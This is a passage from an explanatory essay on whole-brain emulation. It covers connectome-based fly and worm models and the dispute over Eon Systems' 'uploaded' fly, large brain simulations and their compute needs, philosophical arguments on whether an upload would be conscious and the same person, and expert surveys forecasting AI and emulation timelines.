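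The model did badly with inhibitory neurons. All its neurons are silent until something excites them, and inhibiting a silent cell changes nothing. The model also missed the role of a neuron that probably works through neuropeptides. Both behaviours are short, inborn reactions, which should be the easiest kind to recover from a map.

Another team, led by Janne Lappalainen, held the mapped wiring of the fly's motion-vision system fixed and had a computer train the network, adjusting 734 unknown quantities until it could detect movement. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in a Russian science newspaper, reports that the resulting activity matched the findings of about 25 independent studies whose data the team had not used for training. This is good evidence that wiring greatly limits what a circuit can do, even if it doesn't determine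 every detail.

### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats, beside a display of flickering neurons. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), Michael Andregg, the company's chief executive, called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". Philip Shiu, the lead author of the 2024 model, is the company's head of engineering.

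Eon Systems' technical post *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published two days later, explains that events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in Shiu's model. The program then reads the activity of a few output neurons, turns it into commands for a simulated body, and repeats the cycle every 15 milliseconds.

| Part of the demonstration | Source |
|---|---|
| When to eat, clean, turn or walk faster | A few output neurons in the 2024 brain model |
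| How much those neurons affect the body | Conversions that Eon's engineers chose by hand |
| Leg movements | Control programs trained to imitate real flies |
| Shape and joints of the body | An X-ray scan of another fly |
| Vision | A separate model, with little effect on behaviour |

So the connectome supplied something like a steering wheel and pedals, a comparison Eon Systems itself makes. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, and roughly 15,000 in its nerve cord that turn those commands into movements. Eon used a handful of the command neurons and none of the nerve cord. EPFL's *Simulating how fruit flies see, smell, and navigate* describes how the Swiss university's engineers had already given the body, NeuroMechFly, virtual eyes and antennae without using a connectome.

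The 91% is the share of the 2024 model's predictions that proved correct. The model had no body at that point, so the figure does not measure the virtual fly's behaviour. Eon's announcements also cited 95%, a figure that Троицкий вариант — Наука could not find in the 2024 paper. It may come from the test of 106 neuron types, where 101 predictions were right.

Some of the harshest critics want mind uploading to succeed. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, called the video misleading in a post on X. He thought a true fly upload was probably years or decades away, because researchers still have to measure how each type of neuron and synapse behaves. The Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation, argued in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the body model disguised the brain model's mistakes, because a body already programmed to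 walk can turn almost any signal into fly-like steps. The virtual world was also so simple that the fly may have had only one sensible thing to do at each moment.

The technology site The Verge interviewed other researchers for *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026). Alexander Bates of Harvard wanted clear measures of how well the virtual fly matched real ones, and added, "Also, the fly does not fly." Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon objected that the model lacked neurotransmitters and connection strengths. His objection is slightly too harsh, since the model uses predicted neurotransmitters and synapse counts as rough substitutes, but he was right that it contains no direct measurements of either.

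Later in March, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington showed that a realistic walk can be misleading. The group connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained a small network to translate between them. This "digital sphinx" walked convincingly on six legs, although worms have no legs and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* also quotes Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia research campus, who suspected that a random network might make Eon's fly walk just as well.

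The comparison isn't exact. The Transmitter reported that Eon had trained its connections in a similar way, but the company's post says that engineers set them by hand and that only the body's controllers had learned from real flies. Turaga is probably right about walking, which the body can do without help. He is less likely to be right about feeding, because the sugar response disappeared when Shiu's team shuffled the wiring. But a one-line rule, "if there is sugar, eat", would look the same on video. Eon could settle much of this by repeating the demonstration with shuffled wiring.

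Shiu partly agreed with the critics, telling The Transmitter that it was fair to say the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg stood by his claim when The Verge asked him again, but said that uploading has levels and that Eon had never promised a perfect replica. His post had admitted that the fly could not form long-term memories. If such a partial match counts as uploading, the 2024 model was already an upload before Eon gave it a body, and so are many ordinary models in neuroscience. By mid-October the company had not published a peer-reviewed paper on the work.

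A more complete test is becoming possible because the male fly map of September 2026 includes the nerve cord, which lets modellers follow signals much closer to the muscles. Hobbyists soon posted videos of the virtual male playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how several of them worked and found that most lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the *Beat Saber* video admitted that the fly had learned a single song and made little use of what it saw.

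Training a connectome can still be useful research. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) turned the fly's whole wiring diagram into a neural network and trained it by trial and error to move a virtual body in several ways. But this training changes the network to suit the task, so good performance doesn't show that the real fly solves the task the same way.

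### Forty years of worms

The worm should be the easiest animal to emulate, since it has only about 300 neurons and scientists have had a map of its wiring since 1986. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, set out to simulate the whole animal, from ion channels to behaviour. Its virtual worm can crawl, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that signals run from the simulated neurons to the body but not back. Researchers had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project had to borrow many values from other species.

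BAAIWorm, published in 2024, sends information from the body back to the neurons. It models 136 neurons in fine detail, with 14 kinds of ion channel, and a body with 96 muscles. The virtual worm zigzags towards food much as a real one does. Its developers checked five of the modelled neurons against electrical recordings and inferred the properties of the others from the groups they belong to. The model covers less than half of the worm's nervous system and one type of behaviour.

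Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks directly on recordings from 284 worms, without modeling the biology. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. The researchers estimated that they would need recordings from about 8,400 worms to reach roughly two minutes.

The worm is harder to emulate than its size suggests. Its body bends constantly, which makes each neuron hard to track under a microscope. Most of its neurons send smoothly varying signals instead of spikes, and chemicals that spread outside the synapses carry much of the signaling. The worm has also received little concentrated effort. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulating brains of any kind. The slow progress is therefore a reason to doubt that wiring maps are enough without other data, but it is weak evidence that emulation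 is impossible. Flies may even be easier in some respects, because more of their neurons behave like the simple spiking cells in the equations.

### Mice and people

The largest detailed simulation of an animal's cortex ran in 2025 on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. A team that included the Allen Institute in Seattle and Tadashi Yamazaki of Tokyo's University of Electro-Communications simulated about ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, roughly the whole cortex of a mouse. Each neuron had many compartments, and one second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute.

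That was a great feat of computing, but it did not copy a mouse's brain. No wiring map of a mouse's cortex exists, so the team generated the connections from statistics about cell types and the pathways between regions. The model had no learning, no neuromodulators and only crude sensory input. It shows that a computer can run a model of that size, and modellers could later use the same software with real wiring. The Verge reported that Eon wants to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years. That is very unlikely, since even optimistic plans for mapping a mouse brain take about five years.

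Simulations with simpler neurons have reached human scale. In 2012 IBM ran a network of 530 billion artificial neurons, about six times as many as a human brain has, about 1,500 times slower than real time. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai later simulated 86 billion spiking neurons on 14,012 graphics processors. They based the connections on scans of a person's brain, and the model reproduced slow changes in blood flow that such scans detect. Each point in a scan averages many thousands of neurons, so a model can match the scan while getting almost every neuron wrong. The network also had 47.8 trillion synapses, less than half the lowest estimate for a human brain.

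Two large European projects had promised more. Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne in 2005 to rebuild a rodent's brain in a computer, as a step towards a human one, and said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. In 2015 his team published a model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. An algorithm placed the synapses where the branches of neighbouring cells came close together. The model reproduced several patterns of activity that biologists had seen in real tissue, without being tuned to each one. When the project ended in 2024, its cortical models had grown to about four million neurons, but it had not simulated a complete rodent brain in that detail.

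Markram also helped to launch the Human Brain Project, which the European Union supported from 2013 to 2023 at a total cost of about €600 million. Its early plans included a simulation of the entire human brain. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow aims and poor management, and the project then changed its leadership and concentrated on shared tools. It produced useful results, including a detailed atlas of the brain, computers with circuits modelled on neurons, and personalised models that doctors are testing as a guide to epilepsy surgery, but it never came close to simulating an entire human brain. Its planners had counted on larger computers and better software to make up for data that nobody had collected.

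### Computers large enough for a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report estimated what a computer would need to run a human brain in real time at several levels of detail.

| What the program tracks | Operations per second | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 10 petabytes |
| Electrical activity in each compartment | 10²² | 10 petabytes |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 1,000 petabytes |
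| Concentrations of proteins | 10²⁶ | 10,000 petabytes |
| Every molecule separately | 10⁴³ | 10¹¹ petabytes |

The fastest scientific supercomputers now perform about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, enough for the spiking level but not for any of the others. The Fugaku run gives a rough check on the estimate for the next level. A human cortex has 1,600 times as many neurons as the simulated mouse cortex, and the simulation ran 32 times slower than real time. Simulating a human cortex in real time would therefore take about 51,000 Fugakus. At 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second each, they would perform about 2 × 10²² operations a second, close to the Oxford estimate.

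For simple neurons, arithmetic is no longer the main difficulty. Zanichelli and colleagues put the needs of one mouse neuron at 0.3 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, depending on whether the model has one compartment or five. One modern graphics processor could do the arithmetic for an entire mouse brain, but the model would need one to two terabytes of memory and the processor has 0.288. At the same rates, 86 billion human neurons would need

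86 × 10⁹ × 15 to 30 kB ≈ 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes

or the memory of 4,500 to 9,000 such processors. Human neurons may need more than this, because many of them have more synapses. AI companies already run far larger clusters.

Communication between the processors would be harder. If each neuron fires once a second on average, a human brain's 10¹⁴ or more synapses pass on at least 10¹⁴ signals a second. Many of those signals go to neurons simulated on other processors, and some have to arrive within about a millisecond. AI clusters are good at moving large blocks of data on a regular schedule, but spikes are tiny messages with scattered destinations, so processors can spend much of their time waiting. This is an engineering problem, and a slow emulation would still be an emulation. The lack of biological data is a more basic obstacle, because a faster computer can't supply synaptic strengths that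 nobody has measured.

### How to recognise a faithful emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the brain's neurons. Shiu's model just qualifies, with about 91% of the fly's neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues also consider the accuracy of the connections, the variety of cell types, learning, neuromodulators, the detail of each neuron and the precision of timing. None of the simulations they examined did well on all of these. They treat faithfulness separately, since a model could have all the right components and still behave wrongly.

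To show that an emulation is faithful, modellers would have to predict the activity of individual neurons in situations they did not use to build the model, and what happens when an experimenter silences or activates particular cells. The emulation should do clearly better than the same program with shuffled wiring or a worm's nervous system. Its internal activity should also match the animal's, for example in the ring of neurons that a fly uses as a compass, even when the animal is doing nothing in particular.

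An emulation can't be expected to match a real brain perfectly, because real brains are noisy. If a neuron's responses to the same smell correlate at only 0.6 from one trial to the next, an emulation whose responses correlate with the fly's at 0.6 matches the fly as well as one trial matches another. This comparison is a way to test the standard that Sandberg and Bostrom proposed, that a model's errors should stay below the brain's own noise. The emulation also has to match the fly over time and in different states. A hungry fly responds differently to sugar than a full one, and a fly that has had a bad experience with a smell avoids it.

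Memory offers the most direct test of whether an emulation has copied an individual. Researchers could train flies to avoid one of two smells, scan their brains, and give the scans to modellers who don't know which smell each fly had learned to avoid. The chance that the emulations of ten flies would all avoid the right smell by luck is 1 in 1,024. The test would be demanding for both the scan and the model, because this kind of learning mostly changes the strength of existing synapses, which today's fly maps don't record.

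## Whether an uploaded mind would be conscious and the same person

Suppose engineers scan the brain of a woman called Ruth without harming her, and a computer runs a faithful emulation from the scan. The emulation remembers Ruth's wedding and says it feels fine. It might still feel nothing, or it might be fully conscious but a different person from Ruth, as an identical twin would be. Zanichelli and colleagues leave both questions out of their technical survey, so the arguments come mainly from philosophers and from scientists with theories of consciousness.

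### Replacing neurons one at a time

Ruth is conscious because there is something it is like to be her. She feels pain and sees red, whereas a smoke alarm only reacts to smoke. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever the parts are made of.

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, makes this idea precise. He describes a system by its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs. He argues that two systems have the same experiences if they share a description detailed enough to determine all their behaviour. This condition resembles Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition of emulation, so if Chalmers is right, a sufficiently exact emulation of Ruth is conscious.

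His first argument concerns "fading qualia" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red). It starts by assuming the opposite of what he wants to prove:

1. Suppose a silicon copy of Ruth's brain has the same organisation as the original but feels nothing.
2. A surgeon could turn Ruth into such a copy by replacing her neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did.
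3. Her behaviour would never change, because the organisation of her brain would never change.
4. Somewhere along the way, her experience would have to vanish suddenly or fade gradually.
5. If it vanished suddenly, one neuron, or even a few molecules, would make the difference between rich experience and none. No known law of nature has a jump like that.
6. If it faded, then halfway through the process Ruth might watch a basketball game, see the players' bright red shirts as pale pink, and sincerely call them bright red. She would be rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything she felt.
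7. Both outcomes are very implausible, so the silicon copy is probably conscious after all.

The philosopher John Searle described another possibility, in which Ruth realises that she is going blind but hears her own voice say that she sees a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in her brain could hold this horrified thought, because her remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before and the chips are doing exactly what the neurons they replaced did.

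The first argument shows at most that the copy feels something. Chalmers uses "dancing qualia" to argue that its experiences are the same as Ruth's. Suppose Ruth sees red where the silicon copy sees blue. If the surgeon replaces her brain a tenth at a time, at least one of the ten steps must change the colour noticeably. The surgeon could install the chips for that tenth beside the living tissue and add a switch between the two, much like the button in Moravec's story. Flipping the switch would noticeably change the colour Ruth sees, but she would not notice, because her thoughts would run exactly as they would have without the switch. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading qualia.

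Chalmers doesn't claim to have proved his conclusion, and both arguments rely on people's ability to judge their own experience. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, cites the philosopher Ned Block's objection that the arguments beg the question. If consciousness depends on living tissue, Ruth's experience would change during the operation, and she might not notice, since people often miss changes in what they see. Chalmers answers that a rational person paying full attention would notice such a large change. That is true of ordinary brains, but nobody knows whether it is true of a half-silicon brain. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, suggests that if consciousness has vague boundaries and depends on brain activity as a whole, there may be no stage at which Ruth is definitely conscious and badly wrong about her experience.

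Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, doubts that the surgeon could make the chips at all. Neurons signal partly with nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it in impossibly many places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from damaging chemicals. Chalmers can reply that if chips can't do a neuron's job, the result isn't a copy with the same organisation, so his principle doesn't apply. That protects the principle, but someone planning to upload still needs to know whether a real emulation would have the same organisation. Seth's objection is weaker against a complete emulation, which could model the gas inside the computer. But without workable chips, Chalmers loses the series of small steps meant to connect Ruth's brain to the emulation.

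### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in English. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce perfect answers. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, since the man runs the program and still doesn't understand Chinese.

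His paper also considers a program that copies every neuron's activity in a Chinese speaker's brain. He replaces the rule book with water pipes and valves, with one connection for each synapse. The man turns the valves in the right order and the correct answers come out, but Searle thinks that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He argues that simulating a brain doesn't produce a mind, just as simulating a fire doesn't burn down the neighbourhood. He accepts that some material other than neurons might produce a mind, if it had the same causal powers as a brain.

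Functionalists usually reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But his head would then be running two systems, and we could infer little about the other one from his own ignorance of Chinese. Scale also makes intuition unreliable. At one signal per second, the man would need more than three million years to work through one second of activity in a human brain. Chalmers accepts the strange consequence that even a system of people passing notes could have experiences, if it had the right organisation.

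A simulated storm isn't wet, but a simulated calculator does add, as a commenter on the blog post *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* points out. Chalmers (2014) makes the same distinction in *Mind Uploading*, where he says that simulation preserves a property if that property depends only on organisation. Wetness depends on more than organisation, but whether consciousness does is disputed, so the comparison with fires and storms doesn't settle whether a simulated brain would be conscious. Seth agrees that a simulated brain would be guaranteed to be conscious only if computation is enough for consciousness, though he doubts that it is.

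Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, argue that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious must say which causal structure it lacks. They require that a program behave correctly and that disturbing its internal parts have the right effects, because a giant table listing an answer for every possible conversation would match Ruth's behaviour without any of her inner workings. The demand to name the missing structure is reasonable to make of Searle, who never specified the brain's special causal powers, but it is less of a problem for scientists who do name one.

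### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) ties consciousness to a physical property of a system. *Consciousness and AI*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, classes IIT apart from both functionalism and biological views because this property is neither computational nor unique to living things.

Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, start from features they think every experience has. An experience is unified, for example, since nobody sees the left half of a page separately from the right. They infer that a conscious system must also be unified, in the sense that its parts together constrain its past and future states more than they do separately. Their measure of this unity, Φ (phi), is the causal power the system loses under the division that makes the least difference. A group of parts is conscious if its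 Φ is higher than that of any overlapping group.

The theory explains why people remain conscious after losing most of their cerebellum, which contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Tononi and Koch attribute this to the cerebellum's small modules, which work largely independently, whereas the parts of the cortex are specialised and tightly linked.

On this theory, Ruth's emulation would experience almost nothing, however accurate it was. The simulated neurons have only simulated effects on one another, just as a simulated star doesn't bend the space around the computer. The real causes and effects are in the hardware, where each component connects directly to only a few others. Tononi and Koch therefore suspect that the computer would divide into many tiny systems with very low Φ. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and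 colleagues (2024) applied IIT to a simple computer that perfectly simulated a small network of on–off units. The computer and the network were equivalent in function but, according to IIT, not in experience, whatever that function was.

The theory doesn't rule out silicon minds. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that an artificial brain would be conscious if its physical parts had a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's. On this view, Ruth would be unconscious if she ran in an ordinary data centre, but she might be conscious if she ran on chips physically wired like her neurons.

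*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses gradual neuron replacement to challenge this verdict, since Ruth would keep describing her experiences while a computer took over her brain's work. But IIT's supporters can reject Chalmers's fifth step because they already predict sudden changes in consciousness. For example, Tononi and Koch expect that if doctors slowly weakened the 200 million fibres between the brain's two halves, one mind would split into two at a particular moment, after a minimal change in the signals.

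IIT also has problems. Tononi and Koch accept that a light sensor attached to one bit of memory has a trace of experience. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a simple arrangement of logic gates that does nothing intelligent could have a higher Φ than a human brain, and Tononi accepted that too. Nobody can calculate Φ for a real brain or data centre, because there are too many ways to divide it into parts. Even a roundworm's 302 neurons can be divided into two groups in about 4 × 10⁹⁰ ways. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats Chalmers's question to the theory's supporters: if they must consider every possible way of grouping a computer's parts, how do they know that none of the groups has a high Φ? Supporters only suspect that this is true of large computers.

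### Whether consciousness needs a living body

Seth proposes that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He begins with the theory that perception is the brain's best guess about what causes its sensory signals. Some of those signals come from inside the body, and the brain's guesses about them help keep things such as blood pressure and temperature within safe limits. Seth thinks this is why emotions feel good or bad, and that all experience may rest on a basic feeling of being alive.

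Each neuron constantly repairs and rebuilds itself to stay alive, whereas a computer doesn't make its own parts. Seth also finds no clean division between software and hardware in the brain, so he sees little reason to think that anyone could take the mind out and run it elsewhere.

In the commentary *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. An emulation could also include a simulated body with a simulated pulse, although Seth would reply that this is no more a real body than a simulated storm is a real storm. A more serious weakness is that Seth's account mainly explains why consciousness evolved in animals that had to regulate their bodies, which doesn't show that consciousness requires life. Wings also evolved in living animals, yet aeroplanes fly without metabolism. Seth concedes that his arguments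 don't disprove functionalism, and he considers artificial consciousness more plausible in machines that more closely resemble brains or living things.

Functionalism seems the most plausible of these views, but not by enough to justify risking one's life on it. Chalmers is right that nobody understands how neurons produce experience either, so our failure to understand how silicon could do so is a poor reason to rule it out, but it is also no reason to be confident that silicon can. *AI and Consciousness* argues that neither experts nor society will know whether AI systems are conscious, and much of that pessimism applies to emulations too.

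People would still have to decide how to treat uploaded minds. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) hold that a system merits moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests of its own. An emulation of Ruth would easily meet that condition. Because a company could copy her cheaply, it could repeat a mistake about her feelings millions of times.

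### One scan, run twice

Now suppose the emulation is conscious. Ruth steps out of the scanner and goes home, while her emulation wakes up in a virtual room. A technician then runs the same scan on a second computer. Three people now remember entering the scanner as Ruth and expect to sleep in her bed tonight.

On a biological view of identity, a person survives as long as her brain or body does, so Ruth is the woman who went home and the two emulations are copies. On a psychological view, a person survives if someone later has her memories, intentions and character, connected to hers in the right way. Both emulations meet that condition, but Ruth can't be identical to both. If she were, they would be identical to each other, yet they start having different experiences within a second.

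One way to avoid the contradiction is to say that Ruth survives only as her closest continuer, the later person most closely connected to her. While her body lives, her closest continuer is the woman at home. If the scan had destroyed her brain and one emulation had run, that emulation would be Ruth. If two had run, they would tie, and on the usual version of the theory neither would be Ruth. Running a second emulation in another city could therefore determine whether Ruth survives, even though it would not affect the first emulation.

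On a branching view, one person can continue as several. The philosopher David Lewis avoided the contradiction of one person being two different people by holding that two people had shared a single body before the split.

| View | Ruth goes home; one or two copies run | Scan kills Ruth; one copy runs | Scan kills Ruth; two copies run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Ruth is the woman at home | Ruth is dead | Ruth is dead |
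| Closest continuer | Ruth is the woman at home | The copy is Ruth | Neither copy is Ruth |
| Branching | Ruth continues at home and as each copy | She continues as the copy | She continues as both |
| Parfit | The copies keep what matters, whoever counts as Ruth | What matters survives | What matters survives twice |

The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is psychological connection, not identity. He imagined surgeons transplanting the two halves of his brain into different bodies, and both resulting people waking up with his memories and character. If only one operation had worked, he would have survived, so it would be odd to count two successes as a failure. He concluded that he would be psychologically connected to both people in the way that matters, even though he couldn't be identical to both.

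Parfit's view handles the second computer better than its rivals, because nothing Ruth cared about disappears when the technician presses the button. But the view is much harder to accept from Ruth's position. Suppose someone tells her, after she gets home, that she may as well die painlessly, since her emulations are running. Parfit accepted that dying while a replica lives on is about as good as ordinary survival, so on his view she would lose only the hours since the scan. Most people in Ruth's place would surely refuse, and it isn't obvious that they would be wrong.

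Other philosophers question what uploading transmits. Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading could work only if a mind is an abstract object, like a novel, which can exist in many copies. The leading theories of identity instead treat a mind as one particular thing. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, uses a similar distinction but is more hopeful. He thinks uploading would lose the individual but preserve the type of person, and that this might be worth the loss.

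Philosophers disagree about simpler cases too. In a 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive a teleporter that destroys the body and rebuilds it from new matter, and 31% thought the person would die. In a 2020 survey, about 27% thought a person would survive having their brain replaced with a digital emulation, and 54% thought the person would die. Doubts about whether an emulation would be conscious probably explain some of the difference.

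### Going slowly

Kurzweil prefers gradual replacement, in which nanobots would add to the brain and eventually take over its work. He regards a person as a pattern that persists while its matter changes, like the shape of water flowing around a rock.

Chalmers supports gradual uploading with the following argument. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Ruth's brain each month with equivalent circuits. It is hard to believe that any single replacement kills her. If she is the same person after each one, she is the same person after 100 months, when nothing biological remains in her brain. One might object that survival comes in degrees and that Ruth slowly fades out of existence. But by the same reasoning, the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains might be slowly killing us too.

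He also argues that if Ruth stays awake throughout, replacing one neuron won't interrupt her stream of consciousness, so a single stream runs from beginning to end. He considers this continuity an extremely strong reason to say that she survives.

If Ruth can survive a replacement that takes years, she can presumably survive one that takes hours, minutes or seconds. At the limit, the surgeons replace her whole brain at once, which is the destructive scan that many people regard as death. Chalmers uses this to argue that even an instant upload might be survival. But someone who is certain that instant replacement is death, and that speed makes no difference, should conclude that gradual replacement is death too.

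One can resist both conclusions by arguing that the intermediate stages matter. People usually say that a ship remains the same ship if its owners replace one plank at a time, and that a replica built from scratch is a different ship. Ruth's identity might likewise carry over from each stage of her brain to the next. Chalmers thinks this is the best reply for someone who rejects instant uploading. He is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual uploading, but unsure about destructive uploading.

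Gradual replacement avoids an abrupt break, but not the problem of copies. Once Ruth's mind is software, the technician can run it on two computers as easily as before. The surgeons might also have kept every piece of living tissue and reassembled her old brain, which would then wake up and claim to be Ruth. All of these claimants have Kurzweil's pattern, so we can't use it to determine which one is Ruth.

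### Copies made from a diary

Kurzweil calls an electronic copy of a person's brain "You 2", and treats chatbots trained on a person's writings as a step towards it. He and his daughter Amy had such a chatbot made from the papers of his father, who died in 1970. It answered questions by selecting sentences his father had written.

Today's language models can write new sentences in a person's style, but that doesn't bring them much closer to being an upload of that person. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a model trained on someone's diary. If a friend asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will probably invent something plausible, whereas a true emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

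A diary or a dead relative's letters hold too little information to determine the mind that wrote them. A person who wrote 1,000 words a day for 50 years would produce roughly 100 million bits of text, or one bit for every million synapses in their brain.

Chalmers is more hopeful about reconstruction from records. He imagines a superintelligent AI that combines writings with videos, genetic data and brain scans. Human brains have much in common, so the AI wouldn't have to infer everything from the records. That might help it build a convincing person with Ruth's opinions and mannerisms. It couldn't recover a private memory that left no trace in the records, and if it guessed at one, nobody but Ruth could tell whether the guess was right.

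A chatbot that imitates a dead person could still comfort a grieving family. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Catherine Liang, a doctoral student at MIT, calls such an imitation a "digital descendant", which is a better name than "upload". Her colleague Jeffrey Brown II warns that people could harm themselves by letting a model that isn't really them make decisions about their lives.

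### What experiments could settle

Experiments could settle several of the factual claims. Engineers could find out whether a chip can do everything a neuron does, including what it does with nitric oxide. Neuroscientists could test whether they can predict the brain's large-scale activity without tracking its chemistry. If they can, that would weaken Seth's claim that the two are inseparable. They could also ask an emulation about private memories that Ruth wrote down and sealed in an envelope before the scan.

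Theories of consciousness make some testable predictions about people. By 2014, an index inspired by IIT, based on how the brain responds to magnetic pulses, had dropped during every kind of unconsciousness that researchers had tested. In 2025 the Cogitate consortium reported tests on 256 people that compared IIT with global workspace theory, in which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. The results contradicted some predictions of both theories. Further tests may eliminate a theory, but applying the remaining one to computers would still require an assumption that tests on people cannot check.

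Asking the emulation wouldn't help, because a faithful copy of Ruth would say she was conscious whether or not she was. Chalmers's switch experiment has the same problem. He offers to be the subject but sees no point in running it, since everybody knows in advance that he would report no change.

The dispute about identity is even harder to settle by experiment. Ruth, the technician and every philosopher in the survey could agree on who will wake up after the scan and what each of them will remember, yet still disagree about whether Ruth should be afraid. If the scan kills her, the emulation will remember lying down in the scanner and will be relieved that the procedure worked.

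## Expert forecasts of superintelligence and brain emulation this century

In December 2024, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). A few months earlier, the neuroscientists Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed for *What are memories made of?* (2025) forecast a faithful emulation of a roundworm around 2045 and of a human brain around 2125. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile. If machines surpass people at everything, including neuroscience, in 2042, it would be strange if they needed another 80 years to copy a brain.

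### Every task or every job

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the largest survey, in October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked a smaller group the same about every occupation. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

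| Survey | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Yet the 2023 survey's dates for the two are 69 years apart, and Grace and colleagues don't know why. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and name one of the last jobs machines would take over, which may have made them think harder about obstacles. The gap suggests that few respondents had a settled date in mind. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the two questions into one estimate, and finds that other publications have repeated the task dates far more often than the occupation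 dates, so people who read only the headlines get an earlier date than the whole survey supports.

Researchers' forecasts also differed depending on whether they gave a year or a probability. Those who named a year for a given probability expected a 50% chance that machines could do every task within 17 years, compared with 34 years for those who named a probability for a given year.

A machine could do everything slightly better than people without being superintelligent, so Grace and colleagues also asked how soon AI would become vastly better than humans at all professions once it could do every task. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 60% chance within 30 years. The typical researcher thus thought superintelligence would probably arrive within a generation after that point, but did not expect a sudden explosion in intelligence.

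The forecast dates for tasks hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then came forward by 13 years in the survey after ChatGPT's release and by five more in the next. The researchers put the date with a 50% chance 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. The change looks smaller over a longer period, because experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) already gave a median date between 2040 and 2050. However, Müller and Bostrom asked only about machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person.

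Only 10% of the people invited to the 2024 survey replied. Portfolio reports that the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where the organisers looked for people to invite. The answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026, so they predate most of the progress that people now argue about.

### The forecasts of 2026

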